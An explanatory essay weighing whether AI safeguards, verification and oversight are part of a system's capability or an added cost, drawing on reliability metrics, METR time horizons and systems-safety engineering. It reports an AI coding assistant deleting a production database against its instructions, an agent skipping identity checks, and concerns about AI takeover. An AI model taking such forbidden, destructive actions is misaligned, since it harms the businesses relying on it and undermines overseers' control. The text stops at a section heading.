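# Safety, verification and oversight: part of a system's capability or an added cost

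## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) product usually includes more than a trained network. The company that sells it also installs filters that block certain outputs, tests the product before release, logs what it does and employs people who can overrule it. People who build and govern AI disagree about how to classify these additions. On the constitutive view, they are part of what makes the product capable. On the cost view, they are expenses, often worthwhile, added to a product that was already capable.

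An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, although its instructions forbade this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites it among products that appeared capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. Under one of the two descriptions, the assistant could manage databases and only lacked a safeguard, while under the other it could not manage databases.

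A defender of the constitutive view would say the assistant was unable to manage the database, because managing a database includes keeping the data, and an assistant that might wipe it can't do that job. On this view, whatever makes the system do the job properly is part of its ability, whether that is better training, a lock on the delete command or a person who has to approve deletions. Defenders of the view therefore like to compare these systems to bridges, which aren't considered finished until they can carry traffic.

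A defender of the cost view would say that the assistant could write correct database commands both before and after the accident, and that a lock on the delete command does not improve this ability. The lock takes money and engineering time and gets in the way of deletions that somebody wanted, so a manager has to decide whether it is worth having. Safety can still be important on this view, and calling it a cost can even help to get it funded, since nobody budgets for something they expect to be free. The defender would add that a laboratory that spends heavily on safety gets undercut by one that does not. The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* presents this as the standard objection to expensive safety measures, and answers that developers could reserve them for the fewer than one per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk.

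This dispute mixes three questions that have separate answers: what a capability is, what a check costs, and who bears the loss when there is no check. Someone can think, for example, that checking is part of a system's capability and also that it is prohibitively expensive.

### An agent that decides refunds

The same questions come up in a more ordinary product, such as an AI agent that decides refund requests for an online shop. An AI agent is software built around a model that can take actions as well as write text. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and the shop's refund policy, and decides whether to give a refund.

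Before a refund is paid, an automatic checker compares the decision with written rules: the order must exist, the customer must not already have been refunded, and the refund must not exceed the price paid. A log records the message, order record and policy version the agent relied on. If the checker finds a conflict or the agent marks the case as unclear, the request goes to an employee, who can pay, refuse or ask for a photograph of the kettle.

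The shop could remove the checker, the log or the employee and still have a system that decides refunds. The two camps disagree about whether that system would have the same capability at a lower price, or less capability. Whether the checker is worth paying for is a separate question, which depends on error rates and the cost of the employee's time.

### Models, systems and capabilities

A model is the trained network, and a system is that model together with its tools, filters, tests, people and procedures.

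*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" was often ambiguous. It proposes defining a model narrowly, as the trained parameters plus the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. Under that definition, filters and guardrails are part of the system but not the model, even when a company sells the whole bundle as a "model". Companies have used the terms inconsistently in their own documents. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind described safety filtering in a document that it still called the Gemini 3 Pro "Model Card". Agents are easier to classify. The European Commission advises that an AI agent will typically contain a model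 and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

Safety engineers define a system more broadly. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in dangerous machinery for nearly 40 years, argued in Communications of the ACM that an analysis of a system should include the humans and organisations that control it. On her account, the shop's employee is as much a part of the refund system as the checker.

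A capability is what a system can do, to a stated standard and under stated conditions. For example, "this van can carry a tonne" is understood to mean that it can do so repeatedly, on an ordinary road, without breaking an axle. Much of the dispute is about how much the standard has to include. For a system that handles refund requests, the standard could be only that it decides them, or it could also require that it decides them correctly and without telling one customer another's address.

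### Safety and reliability

Safety means keeping the harm that a system causes, including when it fails, within acceptable bounds. A gas boiler that shuts off the gas when its flame goes out is safe in this sense, even though it stops heating the house. The shut-off valve is a safeguard, a mechanism meant to prevent or limit harm. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. A bus that arrives on time in snow as well as in sunshine is reliable.

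Researchers define safety differently. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records three kinds of definition from participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop. Some meant that the system never enters a forbidden state (for example, a car never exceeds the speed limit), some meant protection against attackers, and some meant that the people who deal with the system can understand what it will do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the property of not causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the setting of use, which is closer to ordinary usage. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that a well-aligned model can still behave unsafely once developers connect it to tools and memory.

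Reliability has an older and more exact definition, from the American National Standards Institute: the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* and point out that a system can be safe but unreliable, or reliable but unsafe. For example, a lift that stops between floors every week with its brakes on is unreliable but fairly safe, while one that runs perfectly for ten years and then drops is reliable but unsafe.

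A system can cause harm without failing. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert but more dangerous to fire in the mall. In another of her examples, a chemical plant makes its product without interruption while polluting the land around it.

Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a branch of an agent's reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. By "safety" they mean only that failures have bounded consequences. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability. For example, an agent that fails the same task on every attempt gets full marks for consistency. They leave the safety score out of their overall average and treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint, to look at separately, because averages can hide rare disasters. The score is one minus the product of the probability that the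 agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach, which runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 40 per cent of its tasks, always with low severity. It scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90. Another breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its tasks, always with high severity, and scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If a high-severity breach means wiping the company's records, most buyers would prefer the first agent despite its lower score.

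The term "failure" also needs a definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends counting it as a success when a system notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a human. By that rule, every refund request that the agent rightly passes to the employee is a success, though a manager who counts only the requests the agent settles alone would record it as a failure.

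### Alignment

Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. A taxi driver who knows every street but takes a longer route to run up the fare is capable and misaligned. A new driver who gets lost trying to take the shortest route is aligned but not capable enough.

People also use "alignment" in other senses, and the choice of sense can settle the dispute in advance. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others call it aligned if it does not create or worsen harmful social trends. For a third group, alignment means avoiding future systems that pursue their own goals and take control away from humans.

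If alignment means doing tasks well, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Alignment is then the same as capability, so the constitutive view is true by definition. If alignment means avoiding a takeover, the danger comes from competence. Jha and colleagues note that researchers worried about takeover may object even to work that makes models state fewer falsehoods, unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it also makes the models more competent. The claim that alignment is capability is therefore close to trivial under the first meaning and looks false under the second.

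### Verification, provenance and oversight

A specification states what a system must and must not do, and verification is checking that an output or a system meets it. A pharmacist verifies when she compares the box with the prescription. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes verification from validation, which is checking whether the specification was the right one. The box can match the prescription even if the prescription is wrong.

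Leveson thinks most of the problems arise here. She reports that, of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, none came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The refund checker has the same weakness, because it will enforce the shop's returns policy even if that policy breaks consumer law.

Provenance is a record of where an output, a dataset or a piece of code came from and what people or programs have done to it since. A buyer can check a used car's service book, for example, to see who last worked on the brakes. Similarly, when a customer complains, someone can use the refund agent's log to find out whether the agent misread the policy or read an old version of it.

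Oversight is supervision of a running system by people or other software with the power to intervene. A driving instructor oversees a learner because she has her own brake pedal and can do more than shout. The shop's employee exercises oversight because the payment isn't made until the employee decides. An accountant who reads the log a month later does useful work, but too late to stop the payment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI inside their own companies, and human operators may then struggle to check the supervision itself.

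### Three meanings of "external cost"

When somebody calls a safeguard an external cost, the phrase can mean any of the following.

- An expense added to the budget. The shop pays for the checker's computing and the employee's wages, and customers wait longer. Applied to alignment, this is the "alignment tax": the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one.
- A component outside the system's boundary. Here "external" describes where a thing sits, and money does not come into it.
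- A loss that falls on third parties, which economists call an externality. Leveson's polluting chemical plant is the textbook kind.

In the refund case, the shop chooses how much checking to pay for, and it loses money if the agent pays a refund in error. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money despite having no say in how much checking was done. If the agent's reply to one customer includes another's home address, the harm falls on someone who never asked for a refund.

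A safeguard can be external in one of these senses but not another. The checker is an added expense. It is outside the model but inside the system, so whether it counts as external depends on which of the two a speaker means. It prevents some losses to third parties and is not itself one. The employee is also an added expense, and is inside the system as Leveson defines it, though probably outside the "machine-based" system that Sun and colleagues define. A publicly funded consumer ombudsman who hears complaints about the shop is outside the system by any definition and costs the shop nothing.

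The fact that the shop pays extra for the checker therefore does not show that the checker is separate from the system. The shop pays for the model too, and nobody considers the model an add-on. The checker also costs the same whether or not it counts as part of the system.

### What depends on the answer

Measurement comes first, because developers tend to improve what they score. Most tests of agents report the average share of tasks the agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through two such tests and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They want the two scored separately, which a defender of the cost view can easily accept. The constitutive view requires a more awkward change, to the success rate itself. If an agent correctly granted a refund but exposed somebody's address, the task would no longer count as a success.

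Budgets depend on the same choice. If the checker is part of the product, a delay in the checker delays the launch, whereas a checker treated as overhead competes with other overhead and is easy to cut in a bad quarter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents, which suggests that buyers would reward safer ones. Yet it also observes that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, so either developers do not expect that reward to cover the expense or much of the benefit goes to other people. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research to address the gap between private incentives and public welfare, a remedy that would be hard to justify if the market already paid for enough of that research.

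Legal duties depend more on the boundary between model and system than on cost. The European Union's AI Act places some obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models and others on companies that provide high-risk systems, so someone has to decide where the model ends. Courts face the same problem. Sun and colleagues describe a September 2025 case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. The app ran on an underlying model, but the court blamed the app's developers because it found that the components around the model had led it to produce the material.

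## What it takes for a system to have a capability

Someone who says that an AI agent can decide refund requests may mean that it has decided at least one correctly, that it usually decides them correctly, or that it does so every time a mistake would matter. People use "can" about each other in all of these ways. A footballer who once scored from the halfway line can truthfully say that he can do it, but a coach wouldn't pick him for that. When a hospital asks whether a nurse can calculate a dose, it means whether she will get it right on every shift.

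The two sides often mean different things when they say what a system can do. When defenders of the cost view point out that Replit's assistant could write correct database commands, they mean that it usually did. Opponents who reply that it could not manage a database are using the strictest reading, under which a single wiped database shows that it lacked the capability.

### Ability as success when trying

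Some philosophers hold that a person is able to do something if she succeeds on a large enough share of the relevant occasions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite Ernest Sosa, John Greco and Thomas Hurka among those who say that ability requires reliability. Such an account still has to specify how large the share must be and which occasions are relevant. For example, a surgeon's failures during an earthquake probably don't count against her ability to operate.

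Machine learning researchers have proposed similar definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. A task is practically impossible for the model if the probability is below a tiny threshold, and reliably solvable if it is above a higher one. A success between the two thresholds may be a lucky guess. The higher threshold can be anywhere up to 100 per cent, so somebody has to choose it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test questions. By that definition, one wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks a capability, because the question may have been ambiguous or the marking software may have misread the answer.

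Another approach is to say that a person can do something provided she would do it if she tried. This idea goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1910. Harding and Sharadin combine it with the demand for reliability, and they want their account to meet three requirements.

- More reliable success should be stronger evidence of ability. They imagine a program that picks every word at random. It could in principle produce a correct legal opinion, but nobody would conclude that it can practise law.
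- A model can have an ability and fail to show it, as a person can in a badly lit room. Models often do much better when the user words the request differently, and it would be odd to think that the wording gave them a new ability.
- Accidental success should not count. If a user tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything.

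Accidental success is also a practical problem. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but researchers traced much of the score to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Harding and Sharadin's definition is roughly that a model can do X if there are some background conditions, including the prompt and the settings, under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to do X. "Trying" here means only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X, and does not imply that the model has a mind.

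An evaluator can test whether a system's output depends on what matters to the task. She changes something relevant and checks that the output changes, then changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same. With an agent that issues refunds, for example, she could raise the price on an order from £30 to £40, which should change the refund, and then reword the customer's complaint, which should not. If the agent pays £30 in every case, it was not working from the price. She discards the outputs that fail this test and counts successes among the rest.

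The test has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the wording is relevant, so the evaluator has little that is irrelevant to vary. If the evaluator has to discard most of the outputs, the rest are weak evidence. Two models that behave identically may also work differently inside, and no behavioural test can reveal that difference.

Harding and Sharadin's definition is also generous, because it only requires success under *some* background conditions. An evaluator may search for the prompt that suits the model best, while a shop using the model has to work with whatever its customers type. Harding and Sharadin therefore separate a generic ability from a "deployment-specific" one, which a model has only in a particular setting. They conclude that if a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its generic ability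 to produce such outputs but lack the ability in that deployment. They compare it to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which people can still break in general, though not while it is wrapped.

They treat safety training in much the same way. Training on human ratings makes a model far less likely to try to write hate speech, but they think it barely changes what would happen if the model did try. Their evidence is that clever prompts and a little further training bring the behaviour back. A harder case for them is an imaginary model trained so well that no prompt could ever make it try. Most people would say that this model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They accept that this is a problem. Their solution, borrowed from work on human ability, is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

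This helps explain the disagreement between the two camps, which are concerned with different abilities. A lock on the delete command doesn't change an assistant's generic ability to write database commands, as defenders of the cost view point out. But it does change what the assistant can do with one company's data, which is the ability that defenders of the constitutive view care about. Whether the lock counts as part of the system that has the ability is a separate question, which Harding and Sharadin regard as largely a matter of convention.

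### At least one success, or all successes

Evaluators use two standard scores for repeated tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

An agent that gets a refund decision right 90 per cent of the time will score almost exactly 100 per cent over eight independent attempts if only one has to succeed (pass@8), but 43 per cent if all eight do. The first score is so high because the chance of failing every attempt is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The second is the chance of succeeding every time, 0.9⁸.

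The assumption that tries are independent matters a great deal. A second agent could also get 90 per cent of decisions right by always handling nine kinds of request correctly and always getting a tenth kind wrong, where each kind makes up a tenth of the requests. For a request picked at random, its pass@8 and its pass^8 would both be 90 per cent. The shop could find the tenth kind of request and send it to an employee, which wouldn't work with the first agent because its errors aren't confined to one kind of request.

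Real models fall somewhere between these two agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, sometimes solved another third, and never solved the rest, so it solved about two thirds at least once. If it had a 50 per cent chance of solving each task on every try, six tries would have produced at least one success on about 98 per cent of the tasks and six successes on less than 2 per cent.

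### Why dangerous abilities need a different standard

For most abilities, Harding and Sharadin require a model to succeed reliably. In a footnote, they make an exception for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, where evaluators may be concerned if the model exercises the ability in even one situation.

The exception makes sense because a person misusing a model can choose among its answers. Somebody who wants instructions for making a toxin can ask thousands of times and needs only one good answer. If a model gives a usable answer once in 1,000 tries, a person who asks 5,000 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting one. They would also have to recognise it, which may be the harder part for someone without training. An evaluator who looked only at the average would record a success rate of 0.1 per cent and might conclude that the model can't do it. When testing for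 dangerous capabilities, she should measure pass@k with a large k and search for the prompts that work best, since an attacker will do the same.

The shop can't throw away its agent's bad decisions in this way, because each one goes to a real customer. A buyer therefore needs something closer to pass^k, measured on the messages customers send. The same model can correctly be judged capable in a safety evaluation and not capable enough in a purchasing decision. Advertising a model with pass@k would overstate its reliability, and reporting its dangerous abilities as averages would understate the risk.

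### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure what the buyer cares about. They used two tests to evaluate 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run calculations. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

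Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each instruction five ways in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agent's tool calls with a 20 per cent probability, and in a separate run they changed the format of dates and field names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and another model searched the record of the run for broken rules. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

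| Dimension | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for tasks the agent gets right (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
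| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Over the roughly 24 months these models cover, accuracy rose steadily on both tests, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but several did noticeably worse when a user reworded a request, especially on GAIA. The researchers found this counterintuitive, since a server error seems like a bigger obstacle than a typo.

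Newer models did break fewer rules, and the most common remaining breach was getting an amount of money wrong, for example in a refund. Calibration also improved, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Discrimination matters more to the shop than calibration, because an agent that correctly estimates its success rate at 80 per cent but can't identify which of its decisions are wrong can't tell the shop which requests to pass to the employee.

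Another exception is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Their formula suggests a second explanation. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. A model that always fails a task therefore gets the same consistency score on it as one that always succeeds.

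| Success rate on a task | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

An agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds, so the metric is separate from capability by design. This is reasonable for measuring how predictable an agent is, since a shop can plan around a kind of request that the agent always gets wrong. But if a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. A small model could score well by failing the hard tasks every time. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder tasks, which the researchers attribute to low accuracy.

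The gap between accuracy and reliability is therefore partly a product of the definition, but the trouble with reworded requests and the poor discrimination on GAIA do not depend on this formula. Using only five runs has the opposite effect, because it can make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds on a task 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all five runs and so appearing perfectly consistent. The researchers also turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, and they warn that agents may be less reliable with the settings that people use to get the best accuracy.

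### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that nobody needs to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model with 100 per cent accuracy is consistent because it always succeeds, and it can truthfully claim to be certain every time.

They reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect, which current models are far from achieving on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to continue because researchers keep writing harder tests. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ a lot, since one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails on different ones.

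The reply is convincing for the agents tested, but for consistency the objection applies well before accuracy reaches 100 per cent. An agent's average consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy, because the average of some squares is never less than the square of their average. At 50 per cent accuracy the score can be anything from 0 to 1, but it must be at least 0.64 at 90 per cent and at least 0.96 at 99 per cent. The point about harder tests doesn't do much to answer this, because a shop's refund requests don't get harder when researchers write a harder test. On a fixed job like that, a model's accuracy could get close enough to 100 per cent to guarantee high consistency.

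How accurate an agent must be depends on the job. At 99 per cent accuracy, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a week for a shop makes about ten wrong decisions a week, and it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 requests in a row without a mistake.

The researchers concede more than they need to about robustness and safety. A model could answer all 165 GAIA questions correctly and still go wrong when a user asks one of them with typos, because the accuracy score covers only the original wording. On τ-bench, an agent passes if the database ends up right. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the check on the caller's identity. An agent could break this rule on every call and still have perfect accuracy.

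Someone who holds that capability is enough for safety could adopt the constitutive view's stricter success rate, which counts skipping the check as failing the task. A more capable agent would then be safer by definition. A defender of the cost view scores accuracy and rule-following separately, so they can't say that higher accuracy will make an agent follow the rules.

### Task length at 50 and 80 per cent success

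The choice of threshold also affects the best-known measurements of AI progress. METR times human experts on a large set of software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a human. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and METR also publishes the length at which it is 80 per cent. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

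*tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizon more than five times shorter. The figures for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

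METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This is an extrapolation far outside the range METR thinks it can measure, but it suggests how much shorter the horizon could be for a buyer who needs near-certainty.

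The 50% figures have risen quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the newest models solve nearly all of METR's tasks and there are few long ones left for them to fail. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the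 capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and were getting harder to measure.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph built on it doesn't address reliability at all. He notes that the best models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks at 80% or 95%. He is right that nobody should hand over a job based on a 50% horizon, but the low threshold is easier to defend as a measure of how fast models are improving. METR reports that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, and expects the same at higher levels. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* have since noticed the two trends diverging, which may be noise in the latest 50% estimates.

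The growth rate of time horizons is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The 80% horizons may be especially uncertain for models of GPT-5's generation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in that range, so a small change in its success rate could change the horizon substantially.

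METR's tasks also don't resemble the conditions in which a buyer would use an agent. They are self-contained and software can mark them automatically, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes. OpenAI has measured task length on real work inside the company. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the task length at which OpenAI measured 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

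## Whether a check belongs to the system

Harding and Sharadin leave it largely to convention whether a lock on the delete command is part of the assistant. Convention is good enough for many components, since there is little to gain from arguing about whether, say, a roof rack is part of a car. But the two camps want an answer that bears on what the system can do, and "part of the system" is too vague for that.

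A check can be part of a system, something used to produce it, or something useful to have beside it. For a loaf of bread, the equivalents are the flour, the oven and the bread knife. In the refund system, the checker is a part because it runs every time the agent tries to pay somebody. The tests the shop ran before launch helped produce the system but do nothing today. The consumer ombudsman is useful but is outside the system.

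People who say that testing is part of a system's capability often mean that nobody could have built the system without it. That may well be true, but testing could still be an added cost, since a car factory is also both necessary and a cost. But the same tests become part of the running system if the shop reruns them every night and switches the agent off when it fails.

Being part of a system isn't enough either, because what matters is how much the part contributes to the task. An ashtray is part of a car, but the car drives just as well without one.

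### The removal test and the specification test

Two rough tests, neither an established method, help decide whether a check belongs to the system. The removal test is whether the system still does its task to the stated standard once the component is removed. The specification test is whether the task, as specified, already includes the property that the component provides. The tests can give different results because the first is about components and the second is about properties.

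Brakes are the best case for the constitutive view. A car without them can't complete an ordinary journey, which includes stopping at junctions and at the end. They pass the removal test even when the specification leaves safety out. If a racing team cared only about lap times, removing the brakes would still make the car much slower, because the driver would have to coast into every corner.

A car without an airbag completes every journey that doesn't end in a crash as quickly and comfortably as a car with one. The airbag is an addition if the standard is only getting people to places, but it is necessary if the standard also requires the driver to survive hitting a wall at a certain speed.

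A catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust. A car whose converter has been stolen is much louder but still drives. Few drivers would include clean exhaust in their own specification for a car, because mostly other people breathe it, so legislators require it.

The removal test gives the wrong answer for a twin-engine airliner. If either engine fails in mid-flight, the aircraft can reach an airport on the other, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither is needed. The same problem arises with any component that has a backup. The specification test does better, because aviation regulators require an airliner to cope with the loss of an engine, and an aircraft with only one engine can't.

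Whether the refund agent's checker belongs to the system depends on the agent. Suppose the shop tolerates ten wrong payments per 1,000 requests, and the agent makes 30, of which the checker catches 20. The system would miss its standard without the checker, so the checker is part of the system's capability. If the shop then buys a better model that makes only eight wrong payments on its own, the checker is no longer part of that capability, although nobody has changed the checker or the specification. The specification includes correct payment in both cases, and the checker is one way of achieving it.

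| Component | Does the system do its ordinary task without it? | Who usually specifies the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | No | The driver |
| Airbag | Yes, if there is no crash | Safety regulators and some buyers |
| Catalytic converter | Yes | Emissions regulators |
| Second engine | Yes in mid-flight, if the other engine works | Aviation regulators |
| Refund checker | Only if the agent makes few enough errors | The shop |

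### Who writes the specification

The specification test leaves the dispute to whoever writes the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between commercial and military use, so the same aircraft could be safe enough for an air force but not for an airline. The report recommends that engineers, companies, regulators and the public work out the level together. It also warns that setting the level of tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted risks that nobody would accept from an airline now.

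In the refund case, the shop wrote the checker's rules, and all of them stop the shop from paying too much. None of them catches an agent that refuses a refund the customer is owed. If customers wrote the specification, those refusals would count as failures.

A strict enough standard can also mean that a system can't do its job without the surrounding checks. The National Academies compare a vision network that is right 95 per cent of the time with the most critical subsystems in older engineering, which must fail less often than once in a billion. They consider it essentially impossible to close that gap by statistical learning alone, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to cope with the network's mistakes.

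### Leveson's account of safety in whole systems

Leveson has the best-developed argument for judging safety by the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the central claim of her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain it with a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer who examines the valve by itself can learn how reliable it is but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what the valve is connected to and what happens when it opens. The same valve, behaving the same way, may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

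It follows that reliable components can make an unsafe system. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The lander crashed because nobody had allowed for this interaction. The legs and the software both worked correctly, so testing each part against its own specification would have found nothing wrong.

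People can also be reliable and unsafe. Dulac and colleagues note that operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the 1979 nuclear accident there by following their instructions. Operators elsewhere have prevented accidents by ignoring instructions.

Adding more safeguards doesn't always help. A three-engine airliner lost oil pressure in every engine on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A removal test on that piece would have shown, oddly, that the reactor ran better without it.

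Dulac and colleagues rank backups and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by using a material that doesn't burn or plugs that only fit the right socket. This exposes another bias in the removal test, which works only on safeguards that somebody added. Anyone who looks only at removable parts will conclude that safety consists of additions. A plant that never contained a flammable material has no component to take away. Likewise, if the shop never gives its refund agent access to other customers' addresses, the agent can't leak them, and there is no safeguard to remove.

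Leveson's account, which is sometimes taken as support for the constitutive view, supports it only partly. An aircraft's speed and fuel consumption conflict even though both are properties of the whole aircraft. Dulac and colleagues accept that safety likewise often conflicts with an organisation's other goals. The navy could reduce accidents on aircraft carriers by landing planes more slowly, only in perfect weather and only with its most experienced pilots, but then it couldn't train anyone for combat.

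Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from this tradition to an imaginary AI developer that uses coding agents internally. They drew the system's boundary around the whole company and found hazards that could arise without any single component failing. They present this kind of analysis as a complement to tests of the model. They also acknowledge that another analyst would plausibly draw the boundary elsewhere and list different hazards, so even with a careful method, deciding what belongs to the system is partly a matter of judgement.

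### Whether safety can be a property of a model

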